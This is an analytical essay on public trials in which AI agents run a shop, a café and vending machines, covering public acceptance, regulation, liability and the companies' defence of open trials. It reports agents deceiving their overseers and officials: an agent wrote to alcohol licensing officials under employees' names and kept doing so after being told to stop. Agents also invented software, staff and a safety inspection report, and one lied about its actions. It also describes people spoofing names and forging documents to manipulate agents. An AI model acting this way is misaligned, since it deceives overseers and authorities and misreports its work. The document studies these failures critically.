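The trials could also harden opposition. Mrkva and Van Boven found that repeated exposure makes judgements more extreme as well as more favourable. These effects reinforce each other when people already like something, but they conflict when people dislike it, so repetition may leave those people as hostile as before or more so. Publicity about AI bosses may therefore divide the public, making curious people more favourable and worried people more opposed. The warnings about "robo-bosses" after the dismissal and the fall in comfort with robotaxis both fit this, though neither proves it.

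Exposure may make the public more willing to accept and buy AI agents, but the evidence suggests the effect is weak. The psychological effects are real but small, depend on many repetitions, and partly reverse when coverage is hostile. The clearest rise in acceptance, in the Businessolver poll, came too early for the trials with staff to have caused it.

### Did Muse and Dots need the trials?

Large companies began selling personal agents to the public in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts that a user connects, according to Fortune. OpenAI launched them in September for subscribers on its more expensive plans, and on 2 December opened them to people paying $20 a month. Meta's rival agent, Muse, spread faster. Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada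 had set up accounts in a month and a half, the broadcaster CNA reported.

Visits to Andon Market cannot have prepared many of those people for Muse. If the shop had served 200 customers every day from its opening until Zuckerberg's announcement, it would have met fewer than 40,000 people, or about one for every 250 Muse accounts. The real number is surely much lower, since SFGATE's reporter found the shop empty. News coverage reached far more people, perhaps millions, so it could have influenced many of them. But repeated reading has only small effects, and much of the coverage was about agents losing money.

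The trials came before the products, which gives the critics some support, but companies were also using AI to manage money and staff without waiting for the trials. By early 2026, thousands of people had already funded cryptocurrency accounts for agents to trade with. SUCCESS cites a survey of more than 1,500 employers from February 2025, before Project Vend opened, in which 61% of US companies already used AI to analyse workers' productivity or behaviour. Meta and OpenAI could also offer their agents to the huge numbers of people who already used their other products, and an app that people open every day makes them much more familiar with agents than a shop in another city does.

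Setting up an account is also a limited form of acceptance. Some of Muse's 10 million users may never let it buy anything. The number of people who connect a payment card, and the number who let the agent spend without approving each purchase themselves, would be better evidence of whether the public now accepts AI control of money.

The trials are more clearly connected to commercial agents through the companies that build them. According to Sources, Andon Labs' main business is testing models for leading AI developers before release, and it has vending machines in the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Petersson said that when Claude models lied to suppliers and fixed prices with competitors in Andon's simulations, Anthropic took the result seriously and wanted to correct it. Such testing may make commercial agents better and so easier to sell, even if the public's moral outlook doesn't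 change. If the agents do become more honest, some of the extra acceptance would be warranted.

The trials may influence employers more than any other buyers. SUCCESS used Andon Market as the starting point for advice to business leaders on bringing AI into management. It advised them to be cautious by telling workers about the system before they accept the job, checking it for unequal treatment, and requiring a person to approve decisions on pay, discipline and hiring. But it focused on how to manage AI's arrival in the company hierarchy and hardly considered refusing it. A manager who read it would come away with a plan for adopting the technology, even though the shop that prompted the advice was losing money. This is a better example of step 4 than the sales of Muse or Dots, but it is only one article, and there is no evidence that any company acted on it.

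### A study that could settle it

Giving people a single article about an AI-run shop can show how they respond to its results, but not whether repeated news about such shops changes opinion in daily life. Researchers could test that by sending a large group of people short news items for several weeks. They would randomly assign each person to receive accurate reports about AI-run shops, the same number of reports about other uses of AI, or news unrelated to AI. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether a change in opinion came from news about the shops or from AI news in general.

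The researchers should then measure what people do as well as what they say. For step 2, they could ask whether an employer should be allowed to give an agent authority over staff. For step 4, they could give each participant $50 and offer to let a commercial agent spend it, with or without the participant's approval of each purchase. Repeating these measurements some months later would show whether any change had lasted.

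To test the effect of direct experience, researchers could instead invite people who want to try an AI-run shop or a robotaxi, pick half of them by lottery, and compare the winners with the losers. Both groups would start out equally willing, so a later difference in trust would have to come from the experience.

Existing research has done the two parts of such a study separately. Pillai and colleagues texted people randomly assigned headlines during two weeks of ordinary life, but the headlines were about corporate misconduct. Batur and Pendyala asked about driverless cars, a real AI technology, but compared people who had chosen to ride in one with people who had not. Combining the two approaches would be expensive. If stories about AI shops change opinion as little as the texted headlines did, researchers would need several thousand people in each group to detect the change. Pew surveyed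 more than 5,000 adults about driverless cars in early 2026, as did Batur and Pendyala, so organisations that already poll the public about AI could run a study of this size.

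## Whether public trials loosen or tighten the rules

People could stay wary of AI bosses and still end up working for them if the practice becomes established before anyone regulates it. Step 3 of the charge is that regulators adapt to what already exists instead of deciding beforehand whether to allow it. Critics of the trials have not worked out how this would happen, but legal scholars have described it happening in other industries.

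### How a trial could soften a rule

A trial can lead to looser rules if it starts before legislators act. Businesses may generally do whatever no law forbids, so Andon Labs needed no permission to put software in charge of a gift shop. By the time a legislature considers a rule, the shop has staff and a landlord who would lose wages and rent under a ban and can object to it.

Changing the rules gets easier as a company grows. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. They often start in a legal grey area, grow until they are too big to ban, and then get their customers to lobby for them. Uber is the best-known example. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting its growth in 2015, Uber added a feature to its app that showed customers how long they would wait under the limit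 and invited them to write to the city. The city shelved the plan within days, but it imposed a cap in 2018.

Andon Market has a handful of staff and sometimes no customers, so few people would protest if San Francisco closed it. Meta, with more than 10 million accounts for its agent Muse, could already copy Uber's tactic. Weakening rules this way depends on commercial success, which the trials have not had.

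An official who registers an AI-run café as a food business is judging its kitchen, but the owner can later present the registration as approval of the whole arrangement. Operators can also cite a trial as proof that agents are safe. *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (Benedict, 2025) argues that regulators rely on being able to identify who is responsible, hold them to account and enforce the law within a known territory, and that autonomous organisations could undermine all three. A café with a street address and a known parent company undermines none of them, so even if it passes every check, regulators learn little about how they would cope with an anonymous trading agent.

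A trial that fails in public can have the opposite effect, because it gives lawmakers a concrete case to legislate about.

### Driverless cars on public streets

Britain's transport department announced in 2015 that companies could test automated cars on public roads under existing law, provided a driver was ready to take over. Parliament did not pass a full law, the Automated Vehicles Act, until 2024. The Act added to the industry's responsibilities by making the company behind an authorised self-driving system, instead of the person in the seat, answer for how the car drives. Critics could still say that the law adapted to what already existed.

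The sociologist Noortje Marres studied street trials of self-driving cars in London, Milton Keynes and Coventry. Promoters had promised that testing on the open road would help vehicles and the public live together, so in *Co-existence or displacement* (2020) Marres asks whether such trials test society as well as the cars. In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* (2018), Jack Stilgoe uses a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 to ask who is learning from the experiment, and what. A company can learn a great deal from its cars' mistakes while the public and its regulators learn very little, unless somebody makes the company share what it knows.

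In the United States, trials of self-driving cars loosened the rules in Arizona and tested whether California would enforce its own. California required a permit for testing, and when Uber refused to apply for one in December 2016, the state revoked the registrations of its 16 test cars. Uber took them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, and Ducey suspended the company's tests. Other companies continued theirs, and Arizona became one of the first places with a commercial robotaxi service. California reacted similarly in 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, but its rival Waymo kept operating.

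In both states, the failure stopped a company but not the practice. If the same happened with AI agents, a disaster at Andon Café might close the café without affecting commercial agents.

California could act quickly because it had a permit to suspend and had required companies to report on their tests. Nobody issues permits for AI shop managers. An authority that wanted to stop Luna would first have to find an ordinary law that Andon Labs had broken.

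### What Swedish officials were asked to approve

The Stockholm café dealt with more authorities than any other trial, and most treated it like any other café. *Checklist for starting a restaurant, cafe, food truck or other food service*, on Sweden's official business portal verksamt.se, mentions alcohol, tobacco, dance floors, slot machines, outdoor terraces and camera surveillance as matters that call for different steps. None of these concerns whether a person or an AI manages the staff.

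Mona applied for outdoor seating through a police website that did not require BankID, the electronic identity card Swedes use for most official business. It included a sketch of the street, which it had never seen. According to Andon Labs' account, which Willison quotes, the police sent the application back for revision and later approved it. They applied their usual standard, which concerned the terrace. This is some evidence for the paperwork route, since a public authority has now handled an AI applicant as routine business, but it is not evidence that the police lowered their requirements.

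The alcohol licence was more serious. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it then used another colleague's name. Swedish municipalities have to check that the people who control a licensed business are suitable and know the alcohol rules. The department was therefore one of the few offices with a legal reason to check who was in charge, and using employees' names hid the AI's involvement from it.

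Lichtenberg reports that Petersson said the café had passed a labour inspection. The Swedish Work Environment Authority, which normally carries out such inspections, does not appear to have confirmed this publicly, and Petersson did not say what the inspectors examined. Inspectors ordinarily check whether the employer manages risks to staff, such as hot equipment, working hours and stress. A pass would mean that they found no serious fault with those arrangements on that occasion, not that Sweden had considered whether software should manage people.

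Even a narrow pass is a little surprising, given Mona's habit of messaging baristas outside working hours. *The barista is human*, an Associated Press report on PBS, calls this a workplace "no-no" in Sweden. The inspectors may not have known about the messages, or may have considered them minor in a café with a few well-protected employees.

Petersson presented the result to chief operating officers, who were potential customers, as a sign of how far AI-run businesses had come. This is the clearest case of anyone using an official sign-off on a trial as reassurance.

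### Who answers for food poisoning

Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, compared the café to opening Pandora's box and asked the Associated Press who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning.

Present law is fairly clear about who would pay compensation. EU food law makes the food business operator, which must be a person or a legal entity such as a company, responsible for the safety of its food. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* names the café's operator as Vectorview AB, a Swedish limited company. A customer who fell ill would claim against Vectorview, whether Mona had ordered bad chicken or a barista had left chicken out of the fridge. Vectorview could then try to recover the money from a supplier that had delivered contaminated food. Swedish law rarely makes employees pay for damage they cause at work, so a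 civil claim would pose little risk to the baristas.

An injured customer could also sue the maker of a defective AI system under new EU product liability rules, which count software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. The customer would have to link the illness to a defect in the software, however, and suing the café would usually be simpler.

An employer cannot easily escape responsibility by arguing that an AI agent acted independently. The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, describes a case in which the Work Environment Authority fined a company 124,300 kronor even though a worker had disobeyed its instructions. A court cut the fine to 60,000 kronor, but the appeal court restored it. The authority had argued that employers remain responsible even when a worker acts on their own initiative. The case did not involve AI, but a company that chose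 to put an agent in charge would have an even weaker excuse. In California, a statute in force since January 2026 bars defendants who used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Blame is harder to assign than cost. Suppose Mona forgets a warning about a broken fridge, as it forgot earlier napkin orders, and tells a barista that the food is fine. Prosecutors cannot charge Mona, the researchers were not in the kitchen, and the barista followed the manager's instructions. After the death in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver in the test car and decided not to charge Uber. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human, who at the café would be a barista, takes the blame for a system that they barely controlled.

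Karakaya also worried about prevention, warning that mistakes can harm people if a business lacks the "organizational infrastructure" to deal with them. A law that determines who pays after a mistake does not ensure that someone in the café is responsible for catching it, for example by noticing that the manager has forgotten the fridge.

### Whether policymakers cite the trials

No parliament or competition, consumer, financial or labour authority is known to have cited the trials in its published work on agents in 2025 and 2026, either as reassurance that would support looser rules or as a warning that would support tighter ones. If the trials were moving regulation in either direction, policy documents should cite them in one of these ways.

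The documents take their examples from commercial products. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes agents that process refunds and shopping assistants that ask users to confirm simple actions. In *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a joint paper by the CMA and the British regulators of finance, data protection and communications (together the DRCF), the executive summary illustrates the current state of the technology with software that submits expense claims. *Testimony of Sara Steffens*, a union organiser's statement to a US House subcommittee on worker protection, describes an AI headset that Burger King is piloting at 500 restaurants to judge how friendly its workers sound.

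Lawmakers therefore have little need of a gift shop as a concrete case, when Burger King's pilot alone covers hundreds of workplaces.

The OECD's database of AI incidents, the nearest thing to an official citation of the trials, treats them as warnings. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists Andon Market as an incident because Luna lied about its actions, watched employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026) also lists the café as an incident, but contradicts itself. According to its summary, no direct harm occurred, but its explanation describes the AI violating workers' rights, for instance by ignoring their right to disconnect. Software generated both entries from press reports, and the OECD warns readers not to take them as its official view. The entries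 mostly show that the news coverage was alarming enough for software to classify it as harm.

In *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, law professor Bartholomew (2026) also uses a trial as a cautionary example, listing the Wall Street Journal's vending machine and its live fish among the well-publicised missteps of shopping agents. But Bartholomew is more concerned that agents will work too well, steering people towards purchases that suit the seller. Lawmakers who learned about agents from such missteps would worry about incompetence and might overlook manipulation.

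Step 3 is therefore half right. Regulators have mostly responded to agents by applying existing laws, without first deciding whether agents should hold a given power. But they treat most new products this way, and there is no sign that the trials influenced regulators.

### Rules on AI that hires and fires

Legislators began to regulate automated management before any agent ran a shop with staff. The most relevant rules and proposals all date from before Andon Market opened in April 2026:

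| Rule | Origin | Status | What it means for an AI manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | 2016 | In force since 2018 | Restricts important decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing |
| No Robot Bosses Act (US Congress) | 2023 | Not passed | Would stop employers relying only on software to hire, discipline or dismiss |
| AI Act (EU) | 2024 | Rules for employment systems postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 | Will require human oversight and notice to workers |
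| Platform Work Directive (EU) | 2024 | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | A human must take any decision to dismiss a platform worker |
| SB 7 (California) | 2025 | Vetoed in October 2025 | Would have required notice to workers, and human review of dismissals based mainly on software |
| Privacy regulations (California) | 2025 | Apply to automated decisions from January 2027 | Larger businesses must tell people about such decisions and let them opt out or appeal to a human |

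California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 7 because it would have burdened businesses that used even the most innocuous tools. Its sponsor, the state senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a successor in 2026. Steffens told Congress that lawmakers in all 50 states were exploring or adopting protections against harmful uses of AI. According to a paper attached to the testimony, federal law has no comprehensive framework for AI at work. The law is patchy, but legislators have mostly been trying to tighten it. The veto and the EU's delay both favoured employers, but the trials played no part in either.

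Most of these rules depend on whether a human made the final decision. The dismissal at Andon Market would probably satisfy them, because staff at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation and accepted it. An ordinary company could do the same after a ten-second review. European courts have begun to examine whether the human in such arrangements really decides. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, if an employer nearly always accepts an agent's advice to dismiss workers, that advice might count as an automated decision.

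The Platform Work Directive is stricter, but it covers only people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, so it does not protect Mona's baristas.

The AI Act comes closest to deciding beforehand, because it covers field experiments as well as finished products. A developer that wants to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions must get approval from a national authority, register the test and obtain participants' informed consent. Software for recruiting or dismissing people generally counts as high-risk. A test can last up to six months and be extended once. If authorities enforce these rules, the next company that wants to open an AI-run café in Stockholm may have to explain its AI manager to an official responsible for reviewing such systems.

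Regulators can also run trials themselves. According to the law firm Ashurst, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is starting a second round of AI Live Testing, in which it works with firms trying out AI systems. The authority sees the results of such a scheme, so it avoids the problem Stilgoe identified.

### Rules on agents that spend money

British authorities have been the most explicit about agents that buy and sell. The CMA holds that consumer law applies whether a person or an AI takes a decision, and that businesses remain responsible for what their agents do. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* summarises the regulators' joint paper as telling companies that "my agent did it" is no defence, although the regulators warn that the paper is not a statement of policy. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and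 impact on consumers* (2026) notes that the CMA's enforcement powers cover agents' conduct in the same way as humans' conduct.

*AI shopping agents*, by CMS, another law firm, gives the example of an agent that finds an espresso machine for £200 and asks the user whether to buy it. The agent's provider can break the law by leaving out information that must accompany such an offer. This rule assumes that the customer reads the offer at some point. The joint paper points out that an agent may compare products, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, which makes it hard for the user to follow. An agent that needs no confirmation could meet its duty to inform even if nobody sees the details it displays.

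In the United States, a 1999 model law adopted by nearly every state already allows software to make binding contracts without human review. Luna's orders for stock therefore bind the company behind the shop and needed no new legal permission. Bartholomew and Becher (2026), in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, urge regulators to act now on the potential harms of shopping agents.

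Hacker and Holweg (2026) go further and propose a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent, along with a "traffic light" system that requires more authorisation for riskier tasks. Legislators would then have to choose which powers agents may have before companies hand them out, a choice that legislators avoid according to step 3.

Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) reports that many large corporate buyers now forbid their suppliers to use AI agents at all, and that the clause has become almost standard. The law firm considers these bans too broad, because they also prohibit harmless uses such as an agent that schedules a supplier's own deliveries. Still, a year after Project Vend, big companies' contracts had become stricter about agents than the law required.

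On 30 November 2026, the office of Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in an announcement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham's stated fear was of AI that improves itself without human direction, which is a very different problem from an agent ordering too many napkins for a café. Britain will seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks during its G20 presidency in 2027. Negotiators will have to decide what control means. Andon Café already complies if it means that a person can switch the agent off, but Mona could no longer choose its own baristas if a person had to approve each decision to hire or dismiss.

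## The defence that open trials are better than unannounced deployment

Companies do not have to wait for governments to agree on what human control means. They can already put AI in charge of money and staff, and they need not announce it. The people who run open trials say that this is what critics should compare their experiments with. Their defence has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will run businesses anyway.
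2. Trials reveal how agents fail before much depends on them.
3. Publicity lets people see what agents do and judge it for themselves.
4. Small stakes limit the harm in the meantime.
5. Open trials are therefore better than unannounced deployment, in which companies put AI to work on people without telling them and leave no public record of how it performs.

Andon Labs has made most of these points itself. When it launched Andon Market, it wrote, "We believe this future is coming regardless," and added that it would rather be "running it first while monitoring every interaction". It denied that it wanted this future or was acting "for economic opportunity". Landymore reports that Hanna Petersson, a member of the technical staff, gave a similar explanation for the café, saying the company wanted to see "what ethical questions arise" when an AI employs people. Moneywise quotes Lukas Petersson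 as saying, "We want to be very transparent with all the shortcomings of the models." His co-founder Axel Backlund has argued that people should be able to decide whether they want this future.

### What the office machines revealed

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) is the best evidence that trials reveal failures early. By then the company had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Six models had run them. Andon Labs concluded that its agents were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". They used their tools well and coped with small tasks, but they planned badly, and none made a meaningful profit even though staff regularly stepped in.

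One agent announced a happy hour and priced everything at $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against $40 in revenue. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It cancelled orders only after someone asked whether the offer was financially viable and it turned to Andon Labs for guidance.

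The agents' false statements were more worrying. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to fill shopping carts on Amazon with a program that did not exist, and kept adding technical details when Backlund challenged it. Another agent, on a smaller OpenAI model, invented a four-person pricing team and named its members. When Petersson asked for the latest safety inspection report, an agent on the same model made one up, with a date and a note about worn cabinet hinges. A false inspection report could get someone hurt in a restaurant kitchen, so it is useful to discover this tendency when an agent is running a snack machine.

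A trial can expose a failure that nobody then fixes. The report also describes people who used an Andon Labs employee's name on Slack and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to approve purchases. Three months after the report came out, the Wall Street Journal's machine accepted forged board minutes, much the same trick. An Andon Labs agent did reject a forged letter in June 2026, but better models may explain that just as well as the earlier warning does.

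### What a simulation could not have shown

Simulations had already exposed some of these weaknesses without involving outsiders. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) summarises, in Japanese, the company's own history of its work. Andon Labs began building its simulated vending business in late 2024 as one of several tests for dangerous abilities. It wanted to know when an AI could acquire resources by itself, because a badly aligned AI might spend its earnings on its own aims. In the simulation, Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI after coming to believe that someone had hacked its bank account. Later Claude models lied to simulated suppliers and fixed prices with competitors.

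The Slack trick, by contrast, relied on a flaw that nobody at Andon Labs had noticed, so nobody would have built it into a simulation. The software showed the agent only a user's name, so two people with the same name looked identical. A designer would also have been unlikely to anticipate the customer who got the happy-hour agent to put trust and business scores in every message. The agent then seemed to prioritise the scores over profit.

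Real trials also show how far success in simulations carries over to real businesses. In the vending simulation, leading models earned thousands of dollars on average, several times the human baseline. In the results of Make Me a Million-Bench, published on 5 December 2026, all 15 businesses lost money, according to Faisal. They lost $2,742 in total and made only 12 sales between them. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it spent little and sold nothing. The comparison is rough, since the trial lasted 77 hours and the simulation covers a year. Still, the simulation alone would have led people to overestimate how close AI is to supporting itself, which is what Andon Labs set out to measure.

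In the same trial, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to. A simulation could include such a form only if its designers had thought of it.

Other findings are more useful to people who want to make money with agents than to the public. Every sale came through Google Ads, and Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Developers can use these figures to see what to improve, but they do little to protect anyone. The more a trial focuses on profit, the more it resembles product development and the harder it is to defend as a safety measure.

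### Whether publicity lets people judge

Publicity has not always helped people to judge the trials. In the same week of May 2026, PYMNTS reported in a headline that business at the Stockholm café had boomed, and Landymore reported in another that the AI was driving it out of business. By November, Landymore's account looked closer to the truth. Tuutti reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that the cost of running the model often matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

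Andon Labs discloses more about money than most small businesses do. Screens in the San Francisco shop display its sales to the dollar, according to the SFGate report that Slashdot quotes. But to judge an AI manager, people need to know which decisions it made, and the company has been much less clear about that. Petersson said Luna had "full autonomy" apart from signing the lease, yet Moneywise reports that staff still approve significant purchases. Felix Carson, the clerk, told IEEE Spectrum that he felt almost as if he ran the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

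A sceptic asked for logs that separate human decisions from the AI's. On the Andon Market site, the shop's agent agreed that transparency matters but described some of the week's decisions, such as orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, instead of providing logs. A language model's summary of its own independence is weak evidence, especially from a company whose agents have made up colleagues and inspections.

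Publicity also distorts the results, because some people visit for the novelty and others stay away on principle. Some online commenters therefore argued that a proper experiment would keep the AI secret from customers.

Backlund hopes that people will decide, which is harder to achieve than enabling them to judge. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease before the public had heard of the shop, and nobody voted on it. People can refuse to shop there, criticise it or lobby for a law. They could do none of these things about a system they had never heard of. Publicity therefore has real value even when the coverage is poor, but the chance it gives people to object is much less than the power to decide.

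### Small sums and larger harms

The financial stakes were low. Each of the seven office machines had sold about $2,000 of goods, and the $50,000 of store credit was mainly a nominal loss because a person had to approve anything the customer tried to buy with it.

Money is a poor measure of some harms, however. One of the 15 businesses in the newest trial printed funeral programmes with same-day service, and Andon Labs lists two sales for it. If the agent had misspelt the dead person's name, a refund would not have put it right. Another business prepared energy reports that builders need for permits.

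Small stakes also limit what people can learn from a trial. After Project Vend, Anthropic warned of cascading failures across many businesses. A single shop cannot produce such failures, so a series of harmless trials is weak evidence that wide deployment would be harmless.

### Two cases that nobody announced

The defence is most persuasive when it points to what companies do without a public trial. In 2021 Bloomberg reported the case of Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old army veteran who had delivered parcels in Phoenix for almost four years through Amazon Flex, a programme for drivers who use their own cars. Amazon ended his contract by automated email, saying his rating had fallen too low. Normandin said the software had penalised him for problems beyond his control, such as apartment complexes that were locked when he arrived. He appealed and lost. Amazon said complaints like his were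 anecdotal and did not reflect most drivers' experience.

Drivers knew that the app rated them, but not how it accounted for a locked gate or how closely a person had looked at their appeals. The public learned about Normandin only because he talked to a reporter. By contrast, journalists such as Stan could tell readers why Andon Market dismissed a worker, because the company had published its reasons.

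But an open trial at one company is better than unannounced deployment at another only if it replaces that deployment, improves it or brings it to light. Amazon was never choosing between opening a gift shop and using software to dismiss drivers, and investigative reporting brought its system to light. Laws that require employers to explain automated decisions could expose such systems at many companies at once, whether or not anyone runs a trial.

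The second case, the University of Zurich's study on Reddit, was itself an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts posed as real people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers used a model to guess the other person's age, sex and politics from earlier posts. Forum members found out in April 2025, after the researchers had told the moderators. Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

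The Zurich researchers had defended their study much as Andon Labs defends its shop. They argued that persuasive AI already existed, that malicious people could use it, and that careful people needed to measure the danger under realistic conditions. They kept the study secret because people who know they are talking to an AI may respond differently. The first two premises of the defence can therefore justify a covert trial as easily as an open one. The argument that the stakes are small can too, since the Zurich study involved no money. Andon Labs differs from the Zurich researchers only in making its trial public, and even then its disclosure was incomplete, because Luna did not tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked.

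### Choices that the defence leaves out

A company can also test an agent in a closed trial and publish the results, without putting the agent in charge of a shop on a public street. Andon Labs did this with the office vending machines, which stood in places the public could not enter. Project Deal was also closed, and it produced perhaps the most useful finding about agents and money, that people with a weaker agent got worse prices without noticing.

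| Option | Who bears the agent's mistakes | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody outside the laboratory | Tricks and problems that its designers did not foresee |
| Shadow copy of a business | Almost nobody, if staff do not act on its decisions | How people respond to an AI in charge |
| Closed trial | People who agreed to take part | How strangers behave |
| Open trial | Staff, customers and bystanders | Harms that appear only at a large scale |
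| Restraint | Nobody, unless other companies go ahead | Whatever a trial would have found |

At the conference Lichtenberg covered, Petersson recommended a shadow copy to companies, which would also work as a safety test. An agent could read the same job applications as a human manager and make recommendations that nobody acts on. Researchers could then compare its choices with the manager's. Andon Labs did something similar when it replayed its hiring case with other models, without putting any colleague or customer at risk.

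Closed trials have drawbacks because volunteers from an AI company are not typical customers and a company can withhold results it dislikes. Andon Labs pointed out that its office machines were less realistic because people constantly tried to trick them. A promise to publish, made before the trial starts, would deal with withheld results. Inviting outsiders who agree to take part, as Anthropic did with the Journal's reporters, would partly deal with the unusual volunteers.

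A company can also hold back only part of an experiment. Andon Labs could have let Luna choose the stock and left the hiring to a person. Applicants would have had a human manager, and the company would still have learned whether an AI can sell candles and books. It would have learned less about AI managers, and the shop would have been less newsworthy.

### Is this future coming regardless?

Several companies are already trying to build AI-run businesses. Y Combinator's *Light Anchor* describes a startup with one main consumer brand and several experimental shops, all run by agents. The startup hopes to have thousands of businesses running with little or no human intervention. In August 2026 Naïve, a company that builds tools for agents to run entire businesses, announced it had raised $28.5 million. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports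 that monthly revenue at one of the three businesses has grown by 127.7%, while revenue at another is still 3% below its level when it was bought.

This is good evidence that people will keep trying. It is weaker evidence that they will succeed, because revenue is not profit and there are only three businesses. It is weaker still as evidence that the same thing would have happened without the trials, because all three announcements came after Project Vend had made AI shopkeepers famous. Y Combinator also backed Light Anchor, Naïve and Andon Labs, so these are not independent signs of where the economy is heading, and one investor is partly funding the change that its companies predict.

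The prediction that AI will run businesses is also too broad to settle much. Software may well take over stock orders everywhere while the law still requires a human to decide dismissals, as the EU now does for people who work through apps. Believing that automated ordering is inevitable does not by itself give someone a reason to believe the same of automated dismissals. Timing matters too, because even if AI managers are certain to arrive within twenty years, a trial that brings them forward by five gives legislators and unions five fewer years to prepare.

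The claim that many companies are about to run AI businesses anyway, if true, weakens another part of the defence. Those companies will discover most of the same failures themselves, and some of those failures will reach the press or the courts. Andon Labs can still say that it finds them sooner and describes them more honestly, which is probably right, but it cannot claim that everything it learns would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

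### What Andon Labs is building

Banks pay security testers to break into their systems, and this does not mean the testers approve of bank robbery. Critics therefore go too far, as a general rule, when they reply that people who dislike a future do not usually race to build it. Whether the objection applies to Andon Labs depends on whether the company behaves like a tester.

When the company opened the shop, it denied wanting a future of AI-run businesses. But on its Y Combinator profile, it uses the slogan "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and says that it is building one such organization and will "iteratively launch and scale" more. In its pitch to recruits, also on Y Combinator, it predicts that by 2027 the only software AI models need will be safety protocols to align and control them. A company could consistently dread careless AI businesses and want to build careful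 ones, but that plan is harder to reconcile with the claim that it is not working towards a future of AI-run businesses at all.

In September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform behind its own trials. In an announcement quoted by Slashdot, the company offers it "for anyone to run their organization on". Customers hand a business over to agents that have email, a phone, banking, a browser and secure computers. For now, new users must join a waiting list.

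The waiting list lets Andon Labs control how fast Pion spreads, and outside users will probably find failures that running a gift shop would never reveal. But the case made in the launch statement depended on Andon Labs running these businesses first and watching them. The statement also said the company did not want to open a worldwide chain of AI-run shops. With Pion, other people can open the shops, and their aims may have nothing to do with research. According to technews, the company accepts that large numbers of unattended businesses would cause more accidents, and argues that strong automated monitoring must therefore come first. technews considers this logic sound as research but the safeguards still rather abstract, and warns that such systems can spread before anyone understands them.

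The critics are therefore right that Andon Labs is helping to build what it says it does not want, so outsiders should not rely on the company's estimate of how inevitable AI-run businesses are. Its findings can still be true, and a company that wanted only publicity would probably not have published the invented safety inspection.

### When a trial does more good than harm

A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that, without a trial, companies will deploy AI managers widely with probability p, and that this will cause an amount of harm H. The expected harm is pH. A trial makes deployment more likely by d, because it accustoms people to the idea or supplies the tools. It also reduces the harm of deployment by r, because companies learn from the failures. The expected harm is now (p + d)(H − r), and this is lower than pH only if

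(p + d)r > dH

The left side is the harm that the lessons prevent, multiplied by the chance that anyone needs them. The right side is the extra chance of deployment, multiplied by the harm that deployment would have done without the lessons.

Take p = 0.9, H = 100 and r = 5. These numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. Without a trial, the expected harm is 90. If the trial raises the probability of deployment by 0.02, the expected harm falls to 0.92 × 95 = 87.4, and the trial helps. If it raises the probability by 0.08, the expected harm rises to 93.1. The balance tips at d = pr/(H − r), or about 0.047. Other assumptions give other limits:

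| Probability without a trial (p) | Reduction in harm (r, with H = 100) | The trial helps if d is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.026 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.047 |
| 0.9 | 20 | Any possible value |
| 0.97 | 5 | Any possible value |

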